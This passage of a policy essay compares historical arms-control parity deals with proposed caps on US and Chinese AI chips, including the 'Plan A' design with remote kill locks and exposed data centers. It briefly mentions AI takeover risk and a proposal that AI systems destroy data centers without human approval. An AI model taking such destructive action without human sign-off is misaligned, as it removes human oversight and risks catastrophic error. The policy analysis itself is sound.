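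U.S. officials were also divided. *The Bosnian Train and Equip Program* (Lamb, Arkin and Scudder, 2014) reports that most of the State Department's European bureau did not believe in a "military balance," and that American commanders feared for the neutrality of their peacekeepers. The CIA argued that arming the Federation would upset an existing balance, in which the Serbs had more equipment and the Bosniaks had more men. Others worried that the Bosniaks would use their new army to retake lost territory once NATO left.

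The European objection was partly right, because arming the Federation made it harder to disarm Republika Srpska. Republika Srpska at first resisted its cuts, and observers attributed this partly to alarm about the Federation's new weapons. It used every exemption in the agreement, assigning an implausibly large number of weapons to museums, snow-plowing and rock-crushing. It took foreign peacekeepers on the ground to overcome this resistance. They restricted Republika Srpska's training and troop movements, and the OSCE threatened a special audit of its weapons sites. In early 1997, Republika Srpska admitted to about 850 weapons it had not declared, and by October it had completed its cuts.

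People also disagreed about which forces to compare. If the Federation had filled its ceilings, it would have had twice as many tanks as Republika Srpska. But if Yugoslavia joined the Bosnian Serbs and Croatia joined the Federation, the Serb side would have had 1,162 tanks and the other side 683. The United States designed its program for the balance inside Bosnia and left NATO to deter the neighbors. AI negotiators would have to make a similar choice about whether to count chips held by allies or rented abroad.

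#### What followed

The war did not resume. The armies of the two entities merged in 2005, and the Florence ceilings were still in force in January 2025, according to Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*. Parties still exchange data every year and inspect one another's declared sites. An inspecting party can wait until its team arrives to name the site it wants to see, and the host can refuse only if it has not declared that site.

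Lamb and colleagues credit Train and Equip with creating a rough balance, which discouraged the Serbs from fighting again and encouraged them to join a common army. They add that the Federation felt secure enough to cut its forces from over 200,000 troops to fewer than 45,000 within two years. Christopher Lamb was a deputy on the task force that ran the program, so his favorable verdict is not independent. But the study also reports the program's failures, including equipment too heavy for Bosnian bridges and training for soldiers who soon left the army.

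It is hard to credit either the cuts or the deliveries with keeping the peace, because NATO sent almost 60,000 troops to Bosnia and still had 32,000 there two years later. "As long as SFOR [the peacekeeping force] is here, nobody will start a war," an OSCE official told the International Crisis Group. Almost everyone the group's researchers met expected fighting if the force left in 1998. It stayed, so nobody found out whether the balance would have held without it. An agreement between the United States and China would have no such force.

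The buildup also stopped below the ceilings. By outside estimates, the deliveries gave the Federation about 222 tanks, against a limit of 273. Washington approved no later packages to maintain or modernize the equipment, partly because the CIA kept arguing that the program had gone too far. Almost all the equipment is now gone or unusable.

### What made the buildups stop

In these cases, a ceiling worked best when the state below it did not strongly want to exceed it. American voters and legislators were reluctant to pay for ships in the early 1930s, and the treaty limit served the United States as much as a target as a restraint. The United States also left its extra submarine tubes under SALT I unused because it preferred to add warheads. The Federation depended on donors who stopped giving. Hitler, who did want more, accepted a limit while his shipyards were still too small to reach it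 and dropped it when it began to constrain him.

The Soviet case is the best evidence that a limit can restrain a state that is still building quickly. The Soviet Union had been adding missiles for a decade, and the freeze stopped it from adding silos. But it got concessions in return, including limits on American missile defenses, and it could keep improving the missiles in its existing silos.

The leading state's attitude also mattered. Britain could let the United States catch up because it did not expect to fight it. Washington armed the Federation because it considered the Bosnian Serbs the aggressors. Governments that deliberately helped a feared rival reach full equality are much harder to find. Britain feared Germany and agreed to let its navy reach only 35% of British tonnage. Of these cases, Britain's position toward Germany was the closest to that of an American president asked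 to let China level up.

### How chips differ

AI chips can be produced much faster than warships. The Vinson-Trammell program needed eight years for 102 ships, which gave other navies plenty of time to notice and respond. At Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, a state with 10 million H100e could exceed a common cap by 10% in about 16 days. An AI agreement would therefore need earlier reporting than the Florence Agreement, which tolerates a delay for weapons such as tanks by requiring parties to report them when they enter service, but not when they are ordered or delivered.

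The London treaty let navies replace most cruisers after 16 or 20 years. Chips may last only about five years, so under a common cap, chip factories would have to keep running to replace old ones.

A cruiser earns no revenue, so a legislature has to vote money for it every year, and Roosevelt could afford his first 32 ships only by treating them as unemployment relief. AI chips pay for themselves if enough customers want to use them, so companies would push to exceed a cap even if neither government wanted to. Exempting civilian chips would also weaken an agreement. In Bosnia, Republika Srpska claimed the exemption for peaceful use as often as it could, even though tanks have little civilian use. Almost all AI chips are in civilian use, so a similar exemption would cover nearly all of them.

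Neighbors can see a battleship under construction, and satellites can see a missile silo. Satellites can also see a large data center, but not how many chips it holds. Even with ships and missiles, outsiders missed details that weren't visible from a distance, such as 6,000 extra tons in the *Bismarck* or additional warheads on a missile. Hidden chips would also keep their value better than the guns hidden in Bosnia, which decayed without maintenance. In an open market, a stored chip loses most of its value within a few years because newer ones are much better, but if an agreement stopped the development of newer chips, the hidden ones would remain as good as any the inspectors could count.

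## Parity reached by cutting the stronger side

Leveling down has precedents too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a battleship race, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 set equal ceilings on tanks and other heavy weapons. In each case, the stronger side destroyed weapons it already had or was building, but it had reasons besides equality.

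### Battleships after 1922

After the First World War, Britain had the world's largest navy, but the United States had more battleships under construction. If Congress had paid to finish the program it approved in 1916, the American fleet might have overtaken the British one within a few years. A treaty therefore had to limit unfinished ships as well as finished ones.

The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists every capital ship (battleship or battlecruiser) that each navy could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of nearly all their other capital ships, finished or not. After that, each country could build new ones only to replace old ones, within a fixed total.

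| | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Later limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | About 218,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | About 180,000 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Britain began with 16% more tonnage than the United States. Once each country had completed two more ships and scrapped some older ones, the difference would fall to 6%, and only later replacements would remove it.

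The United States had to scrap more than 700,000 tons, according to a press report from the time of ratification held by Utah Digital Newspapers. That was more than it kept. The navy struck the battleship *Washington*, already launched, from its list two days after the signing and sank it as a target in 1924. Britain had to scrap 24 old ships and had also abandoned four new ones before construction began.

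The United States gave up less than it appeared to, because many of the ships were unfinished and Congress had grown reluctant to pay for completing them in peacetime. By giving up ships it might never have completed, the government obtained British and Japanese cuts. It also got formal equality with Britain, a Japanese battle fleet limited to 60% of its own, and an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan, which a looser agreement replaced at the same conference. Britain, deep in debt from the war, avoided a race with a richer country.

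Japan accepted a lower limit partly because its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also gained a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam.

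The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but it defined destruction precisely. Within six months after it took effect, a navy had to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition, radio and aiming equipment, along with either its engines or its side armor and conning tower. The navy then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Under a chip agreement, the leader could likewise disconnect its surplus chips from one another first and destroy them later.

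Competition soon moved to other kinds of ships. Each navy could convert two condemned hulls into unusually large aircraft carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2018). The race to build cruisers also continued until the London treaty of 1930, because a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit their number. A cap on AI chips might similarly lead both states to invest in hardware that the cap did not cover.

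The limits on battleships lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936.

### NATO's 1979 decision and the INF Treaty

In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no land-based missiles in Europe with a comparable range. In December 1979, its members decided to deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles, while offering talks on limits that would be equal "both in ceilings and in rights" (NATO, 1979). NATO would reconsider how many missiles it needed in light of the talks. In effect, NATO, the weaker side in this kind of weapon, threatened to level up unless the Soviet Union cut its missiles.

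The threat was more than a bargaining tactic. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* argues that NATO governments thought the new missiles were necessary, but lacked the political will to rule out a *zero option*, in which arms control would make deployment unnecessary. A follower that started building chips in order to bargain might likewise want to keep them.

In November 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed a limit of zero intermediate-range missiles for each side. The Soviet Union would dismantle missiles it had already deployed, while the United States would cancel a deployment that was still two years away. Fischer writes in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* that many people thought the offer unfair or insincere. Moscow called it propaganda, and Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles began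 to arrive in late 1983.

The treaty that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 went further than the original proposal. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, anywhere in the world (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, 2019).

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
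|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

These figures come from Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Shorter-range missiles account for almost four fifths of the difference between the totals. The American buildup had already closed much of the gap in intermediate-range missiles, although the SS-20's extra warheads still gave the Soviet Union a large advantage.

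#### Watching the destruction

Soviet inspectors saw the first American missile destroyed at an army plant in Texas in September 1988, and both countries had eliminated the last missiles covered by the INF Treaty by May 1991, according to an account held by the Federation of American Scientists. An official American history in its archive counts 129 American inspection teams and 64 escort teams in the first three years. Many of the missiles were in other countries, which had to consent to inspections on their territory (*Implementing the INF-Treaty*). An agreement that covered American or Chinese chips in foreign data centers would need similar consent.

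In March 1987, the Soviet government proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the United States was willing to accept, but the Soviets still kept some secrets. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted the treaty to cover the Oka, a new Soviet missile tested only to 400 kilometers. Gorbachev agreed in April, although his generals objected that this was below the treaty's minimum range. In October, a Soviet government document gave the missile's real range as up to 600 kilometers and recommended not telling the Americans. The Soviet Union destroyed all 239 of its Oka missiles.

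#### Why the Soviet Union agreed

Supporters of the 1979 decision argue that pressure worked. Reagan said in 1982 that the Soviet Union would have little incentive to negotiate unless the United States rebuilt its strength. According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor who accepted the missiles, later called NATO's decision the most important one on the way to German unification.

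Some Soviet evidence supports them. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Pershing missiles were one of two main concerns of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, when Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Gorbachev told an interviewer in 2012 that deploying the Soviet missiles had been a mistake because it let the United States put Pershing IIs within a five-minute flight of Moscow (Gorbachev Foundation, 2012). He compared this to a gun held to the country's head.

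Fischer rejects the idea that Reagan's wider military buildup forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. The Politburo already wanted to end the arms race for its own strategic and financial reasons. In her account, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space, delayed a treaty. Soviet conservatives cited it as a reason to resist cuts, and Gorbachev would not reduce missiles unless Reagan restricted it. According to the notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), the Politburo discussed separating the SS-20s from this condition in February 1987, and the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko called the idea a step backwards. Gorbachev dropped the condition two days later, and he and Reagan signed the treaty within ten months. Fischer's argument is mainly about SDI, so it doesn't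 rule out that the Pershing IIs mattered.

Soviet thinking about war had also changed. Savranskaya and Blanton describe studies from 1968 and 1972 in which military planners found that a nuclear war would stop their own armies from advancing through Europe and kill most of the soldiers. In Politburo notes from May 1987, published by World History Commons, Gorbachev defines parity as a reliable defense that would inflict unacceptable losses on an attacker. He warned that the expense of matching rivals gun for gun would force the country to stop building socialism. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, argues that the missiles would have stayed if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other.

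The new American missiles probably did not change Soviet policy by themselves, because they began arriving in 1983 and the policy changed only after Gorbachev took power. But they help explain why he was willing to start with this class of weapon. He could remove the American missiles his government feared most by giving up Soviet ones it had come to regret.

Gorbachev also had to overrule his military. Defense Minister Sergey Sokolov called the Oka concession a "state crime." Sokolov lost his job soon afterwards, when a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square. An American president would have less freedom to impose an unpopular treaty, since two thirds of the Senate must approve it.

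The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019 (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019). The United States withdrew after complaining of Russian violations since at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

### Equal ceilings in Europe

In the late 1980s, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more heavy weapons in Europe than NATO. Under the first treaty proposals, the Pact would have cut its heavy weapons by about 60% and NATO would have cut its own by about 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The CFE Treaty, which 22 countries signed in November 1990, gave both alliances the same ceilings on heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

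By then, the Soviet Union had moved much of its equipment to the Asian side of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

| | Ceiling for each alliance | Soviet weapons declared in November 1990 | Estimated number moved beyond the Urals | Later Soviet pledge to reduce weapons there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 20,694 | At least 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,828 | 15,000–20,000 | 7,000 |
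| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 29,348 | 25,000 | 1,500 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 6,445 | – | – |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,330 | – | – |

The estimates of what had moved come from *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, published by the Heritage Foundation, which was campaigning against the Soviet transfers. But they are consistent with the total of more than 57,000 in an official American history held by the Federation of American Scientists. The declared holdings come from another chapter in the same archive (Federation of American Scientists). Even after the transfers, the Soviet Union had more tanks in Europe than its whole alliance was allowed to keep.

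Avoiding destruction was only one reason for the transfers. *The CFE Treaty*, a congressional report in the Federation of American Scientists archive, also lists cuts the Soviet Union had announced on its own and its agreements to withdraw troops from Eastern Europe. But the transfers had a large effect on the treaty. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment. According to an analysis of the signed treaty in the same archive, the whole Warsaw Pact's obligation was just over 34,600 pieces, or more than 30% of its weapons.

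The transfers also weakened inspection, because the number of inspections a country had to accept depended on how many military units it declared. Some Soviet units no longer had any equipment that the treaty covered, so the number open to inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. The Soviet Union later made a political pledge, which was not legally binding, to reduce 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the total. Russia eventually moved the deadline to 2000 (Federation of American Scientists). A leading country could similarly send surplus chips to data centers in friendly countries before a chip agreement took effect, unless negotiators counted chips by owner and set an early baseline date.

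Inspection of the weapons that stayed in Europe was strict. Inspectors could reach a declared site as little as 44 hours after giving notice, which left little time to hide large forces. A country could refuse a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but it had to decide within two hours. It could not refuse inspectors who came to watch it destroy weapons, and there was no limit on these visits (Federation of American Scientists).

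The Soviet Union received few military concessions in return. According to the encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty*, the treaty hardly affected NATO's forces, an outcome that would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been almost over. Gorbachev had already announced that he would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from the region without a treaty, according to an account from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. He wanted to save money and to make Western Europe less afraid of the Soviet Union. The second motive appears in Chernyaev's *Notes from the Politburo Meeting, 8 May 1987*, where Gorbachev told colleagues that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had cited the Soviet invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The treaty therefore partly confirmed cuts the Soviet leadership already wanted.

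By 1995, the parties had destroyed about 50,000 pieces of equipment, according to RFE/RL. But the Warsaw Pact had disintegrated before the treaty came into force in 1992, so Europe was no longer divided between the two alliances it was meant to balance. Russia also objected to the special limits on its northern and southern flanks. A 1999 revision would have set limits for individual countries, but it never took effect. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* still credits the treaty with ending the military standoff in Europe, and all Russian troops had left Central Europe by 1994. Equal ceilings for an American and a Chinese group of countries could become outdated in the same way if members changed sides or began making their own chips.

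### Would a leader in AI chips accept similar cuts?

The stronger side agreed to all three treaties, so they can't show how often stronger states refuse. They do suggest what made large cuts acceptable, and the United States meets only some of those conditions today.

Soviet leaders could save money by cutting weapons, and the U.S. Congress in the early 1920s did not want to pay for battleships. Cutting AI chips, by contrast, would cost American companies future income. Still, the 1922 treaty shows that a government doesn't have to be in decline to give up a lead. The United States was rich and growing stronger relative to other countries, but its voters had little interest in a larger fleet.

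A political change could have a similar effect. Soviet planners had concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would defeat their own purposes, and Gorbachev was willing to act on this. An American government that came to see its own AI development as a danger to the country might likewise stop treating every extra chip as an advantage. Kokotajlo already makes that argument, but the Trump administration has rejected controls on AI and promised to keep the American lead.

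China would also need to offer something in return. The Soviet Union got the Pershing IIs removed, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States stopped fortifying its Pacific islands. China has no surplus chips to destroy, but it could, for example, limit its chip factories or promise not to sabotage American data centers. Either commitment would be harder to verify than the removal of a missile, and there is no evidence that Washington would give up most of its chips in exchange.

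NATO's threat to level up was credible because its members could build the missiles, and the first ones arrived four years after the decision. A Chinese buildup is a weak threat for now, because closing the gap with Chinese-made chips would take about a decade. If Chinese factories improved enough to do it within a few years, the United States would have more reason to accept a low common cap, though it would also have more chips to give up by then.

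Chips are as easy to destroy in front of witnesses as battleships and missiles were, but factories could replace a destroyed surplus much faster, within months. When the CFE Treaty was signed, the American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, argued that any Soviet attempt to rebuild would be slow and conspicuous (Los Angeles Times (1990)). The naval and missile treaties restricted new production as well as existing weapons, and production limits would matter even more for chips.

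The cuts also left the stronger sides with other means of defense. After 1922, the United States still had one of the two largest navies, and the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons after both later treaties. Under Gorbachev's definition of parity, the Soviet Union could give up more missiles and tanks than its rivals because it could still retaliate against an attack. A leader that gave up 85% of its chips would also keep its nuclear weapons. Those might be enough if it feared an ordinary military attack, but they would be much less reassuring if it expected a rival's advanced AI to find a way around nuclear deterrence.

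## Designs that combine cuts and buildup

Negotiators could set the common cap between the two states' starting levels or move existing chips from one state to the other. They could also have the leader replace fewer chips than wear out, or restrict how its surplus chips are used. Plan A lets both sides build, as long as most of the new capacity can be shut off or destroyed if the deal fails. The table applies these designs to the worked example, in which the leader has 10 million H100e, the follower has 1.5 million, the forbidden project needs 12 million chip-months, and detection and response take four months.

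| Design | Chip stocks (millions of H100e) | Breakout time (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader frozen, follower grows to 2.5 million | Leader 10, follower 2.5 | Leader's 1.2, follower's 4.8 | −2.8 against the leader, +0.8 against the follower |
| Both move to 2.5 million | 2.5 each | 4.8 each | +0.8 each |
| Leader transfers 4.25 million to the follower | 5.75 each | 2.1 each | −1.9 each |
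| Leader replaces half of what wears out, after ten years | Leader 3.5, follower 1.5 | Leader's 3.4, follower's 8 | −0.6 against the leader, +4 against the follower |
| Leader's surplus may only serve customers, and the limit takes two weeks to undo | Leader 10, follower 1.5 | Leader's 1.6, follower's 8 | −2.4 against the leader, +4 against the follower |
| Each rival can shut off 8.5 million of the other's chips, and does so two weeks into a breakout | 10 each | 5.2 each | +1.2 each |

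### Meeting in the middle

Freezing the leader's stock while the follower's grows would be the easiest of these designs for the leader's companies to accept, because they would not have to give up any chips. But the leader could still finish the project in 1.2 months, so the follower would be no safer. The leader would also lose most of its own margin. Protecting both sides requires the leader to cut its stock as well. Any common cap below 3 million H100e leaves both with a positive margin. At a cap of 2.5 million, the leader gives up three quarters of its stock and the follower increases its own by two thirds.

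The two states could do this in ten stages. In each stage, the leader would destroy 750,000 H100e and the follower would add 100,000. After five stages, the leader could still break out in 1.9 months. After nine, it would need 3.7 months, and only the tenth stage would give the follower a positive margin. Staged leveling down has the same drawback, but here the follower would at least receive new chips while it waited.

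Security would be better if the leader finished its cuts before the follower added anything. The leader would keep its four-month margin until the end, and the follower would get its protection no later than it otherwise would. The follower would then have to trust the leader to allow the promised growth.

The main weakness of a middle cap is that it leaves little room for error. A margin of 0.8 months is about 24 days, and a government could easily spend that long arguing over whether a violation had occurred.

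In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman recommends a gradual approach of this general kind. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that a state can reverse, and add withdrawal periods and outside arbitration. He also wants domestic laws that could survive a change of leader.

The cap could also start low and rise as detection and response get faster. The break-even cap is 3 million H100e when detection and response take four months, 6 million when they take two months, and 10 million when they take 1.2 months. The states could begin at 1.5 million and raise the cap only after exercises show that they can detect and respond to a breakout more quickly.

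This works only if algorithms do not improve. If they became three times as efficient in a year, the highest safe cap with a four-month response would fall from 3 million chips to 1 million. Forethought also favors starting with few chips, but would let AI systems improve through software in the meantime. It suggests favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software and chips together so that stolen code runs badly on other hardware. These measures would hamper a secret project with a few thousand chips, but not a state that broke out using its declared chips.

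A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A* is more optimistic about limiting chips while research continues. He thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could by themselves provide 15 to 30 years of extra time in many cases.

### Moving chips from leader to follower

A transfer produces parity without adding to the world's computing power. If the leader gives the follower 4.25 million H100e, both states have 5.75 million. The leader's breakout time rises from 1.2 months to 2.1, but the follower's falls from 8 months to 2.1, and neither side can respond in time to the other's breakout.

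No way of dividing the chips would solve this, because both margins are positive only if each state has less than 3 million H100e. The combined stock therefore has to be below 6 million, and the two states start with 11.5 million, so a transfer has to come with cuts. The leader could destroy 6.5 million H100e and send 1 million to the follower, which would bring both to 2.5 million without any new production.

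Unlike destruction, a transfer could compensate the leader's companies. At 2025 H100 prices, 4.25 million H100e would cost about $130 billion, although used chips would sell for less. The follower would need almost 3 gigawatts of additional power to run them.

The greatest difficulty is that the leader loses its margin before the follower gains one. Once the leader has transferred 1.5 million H100e, the follower has 3 million and the leader's margin is gone, but the follower isn't safe either because the leader still has 8.5 million. If the agreement collapsed halfway, the leader could not get its chips back. An American president would find it hard to defend sending working chips to China. The Chinese government might not want them, since it has already restricted American chips, partly for fear of hidden vulnerabilities.

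### Retiring more capacity than is admitted

In 1983, a group of American senators proposed a "build-down" of nuclear warheads. Each side could keep modernizing its missiles but would have to retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. President Reagan adopted a version that October, with ratios that varied by weapon type, but the Soviet Union did not accept it.

The same rule could apply to chips. If they last about five years, a fifth of the leader's stock wears out each year. If the leader could replace only half of those chips, its stock would shrink by 10% a year. Nobody would have to destroy a working chip. The leader's companies could still buy 1 million H100e of new hardware in the first year, although that is only about 4% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

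The rule has to be stricter for the leader than for the follower. If both states retired two chips for each new one, both stocks would shrink, but the leader would always have almost seven times as many chips as the follower. Letting the follower replace every chip that wore out would keep it at 1.5 million H100e while the leader's stock fell towards that level.

The leader's stock would take a little over 11 years to fall to 3 million, the level at which the follower could respond in time, and more than five years even with no replacements. The Plan A team estimates roughly even odds of failure within ten years, so a build-down might well end before it had protected anyone.

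Negotiators would also have to measure the exchange in computing power rather than number of chips, since one new chip can outperform two old ones. The warhead proposal had a similar problem, because a new warhead could be more accurate than the two it replaced.

### Limiting use instead of ownership

The leader could also keep all its chips and agree to use the surplus only for running existing models. In the worked example, it could use 1.5 million H100e for any permitted purpose, while the other 8.5 million could serve customers but not train new models. This would protect most of the companies' income and some of the public benefit of AI.

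How much it would protect the follower depends on how quickly the leader could turn the chips back to training. If that takes *t* months, and the other 1.5 million H100e work on the project in the meantime, the breakout takes

1.2 + 0.85*t* months

The leader would need 1.6 months to break out if it could undo the limit in two weeks. The follower could respond in time only if undoing the limit took about 3.3 months, the same delay it would need if the surplus were in a warehouse.

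Most limits would probably be much easier to undo than that. Engineers who controlled the machines could remove a software lock within hours. If inspectors had restricted the connections between groups of chips, technicians would have to rewire and test each data center, but they could work on many sites at once and might finish in days or weeks. A delay of several months is more plausible if the chips were built without the fast connections that training requires, but existing chips already have them.

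A use limit could also make detection faster. If sealed devices reported tampering immediately, the four months would shrink to the time needed for a response. If that were two months, a limit that took just under one month to undo would be enough.

In Plan A, the United States and China begin with a limit of this kind. In the first year, they pause all new training runs but keep running existing models, and each installs devices in the other's data centers to check for training, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a detailed summary from a Japanese consulting company. The devices are not ready, and Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself lists much of the core work on monitoring as not started or not on track.

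Training and use are also not always easy to tell apart. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, goes into generating attempts, which resembles serving customers. A state could also use its "customer" chips to run AI systems that do research. To address this, Plan A calls for publicly released AI systems to be bad at AI research, according to a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* Inspectors would then have to check what the models can do as well as what the chips are doing.

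Checking how chips are used could reduce customers' privacy. According to the same critique, Plan A would allow only 100,000 H100e worldwide to serve consumers under a firm rule against keeping their data. Another 100 million could operate under a weaker version of the rule, out of a total stock that reaches 60 billion in 2034. A member of the Plan A team replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private use. Counting chips would avoid this dispute because inspectors would have no reason to look at what customers asked.

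### Plan A's reversible buildup

Plan A lets other countries catch up by publishing algorithms and allowing dozens of companies in many countries to approach the frontier. Most AI progress would come from more computing power, which states could take away if the deal failed.

Two measures would make the new capacity reversible. First, American chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Second, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China would build its own in Canada.

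Accounts of the plan differ on who would destroy the data centers. In Forethought's version, a state that detects a violation destroys the violator's data centers and stops the messages. In Hamamoto's version, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centers if the deal collapsed, and China would destroy them to keep the United States from getting them. In both versions, a state that breaks the deal loses most of its computing power, and few people die.

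Plan A doesn't lead to equal stocks of computing. According to Forethought, the scenario gives the United States 35% of computing in 2040, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. The American lead over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. Neither Forethought nor Hamamoto describes a rule for setting these shares, so they appear to be a projection rather than a quota.

In the worked example, a reversible buildup can do something that ordinary leveling up can't. Suppose both states have 10 million H100e and each can shut off 8.5 million of the other's. A state that breaks out works with 10 million until the shut-off and 1.5 million afterwards. If the shut-off comes *d* months after the start, the breakout takes

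8 − 5.7*d* months

The breakout takes at least four months if the shut-off comes within about three weeks. Both margins are then positive, assuming the rest of the response still takes four months from the start, even though the states have 20 million H100e between them. Each day of delay shortens the breakout by almost six days, so the result depends heavily on rapid detection.

But Plan A would not put all the chips at risk. Countries would keep "cold storage" equal to the chips they had before the deal, and the United States has 80% of those and China 8%. In the worked example, the leader would keep its original 10 million H100e and the follower its 1.5 million. The shut-off would protect the leader against a breakout by the follower, but the follower would be as exposed as it was without an agreement, apart from the time the leader would need to restart its stored chips. For the reversible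 design to protect both sides, the leader would have to put most of its existing chips under the follower's control too.

#### Would a rival accept the switch?

Under this design, each government would give its main rival the power to cripple much of its economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that leaders would compare this concrete danger with a vague and uncertain danger from AI, and refuse. They would also worry that the rival might use that power for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. Beijing might worry just as much about an unstable American president.

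The lack of rules for settling disputes makes this worse. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising method for building AI systems that learn on the job, and American regulators think it should be banned. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critique compares this unfavorably with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are meant to produce results that don't simply follow the balance of power. A Plan A author replied that the project would welcome a better structure, and that research transparency plus the threat of destruction would still improve on the present.

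Friedman sees a deeper conflict over who benefits, which better inspection can't resolve. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those terms are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign countries that would have to consent.

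Forethought shares some of Washington's likely concerns. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the data centers, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is now. Even if both sides lost their new data centers, China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance, but it would like to see versions that preserve more of the present balance.

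#### A temptation to strike first

Friedman warns that vulnerable data centers could lead to preemptive attacks, seizure or sabotage, or to their hasty destruction after a false alarm. Unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, these data centers are easy to destroy. In the example, a state that shut off 8.5 million of its rival's H100e and kept its own 10 million would have almost seven times as much computing power as its rival.

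The locks reduce this temptation somewhat, because a state can retaliate just by ceasing to send messages, even without working data centers. A state planning a first strike would therefore have to disable the locks on its own chips in advance, and inspectors would have a chance to notice.

A false alarm may be the greater danger. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the same critique of the deal notes that no comparable tool would detect a rival starting a dangerous AI project, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy data centers without human approval once they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a mistaken detection could lead to the destruction of much of both economies before anyone checked it.

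#### Would it work in time?

Forethought doubts that detection would be fast enough. By the 2030s, the computing power accumulated under Plan A could make a resumed race so fast that a delay of a few days would be fatal. A violator could tamper with the monitoring, copy its new model and algorithms to another site before its data centers were attacked, and fly in troops to defend the data centers. Forbidding each state from keeping forces near its own data centers might help.

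One reply to Forethought argues that AI systems could hardly compress a year of progress into a day, because more chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. The same limit applies to the worked example. On paper, a state with a third of Plan A's 60 billion H100e would finish 12 million chip-months of work in less than half an hour, which is absurd for any project that requires a sequence of experiments. The true time available probably lies between these extremes, and nobody has a good estimate.

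A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then stop a European breakout only with Chinese help, and China and Europe could break out together.

Even a government that could carry out the threat might decide not to. Destroying the data centers would be pointless if factories could quickly replace them, so Plan A would also put chip factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy. By the late 2030s, those would make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because the mutual destruction would take its computing from more than half of America's back to one tenth. Forethought considers this reluctance its most serious objection, and cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export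 controls as a milder example of the resistance to expect.

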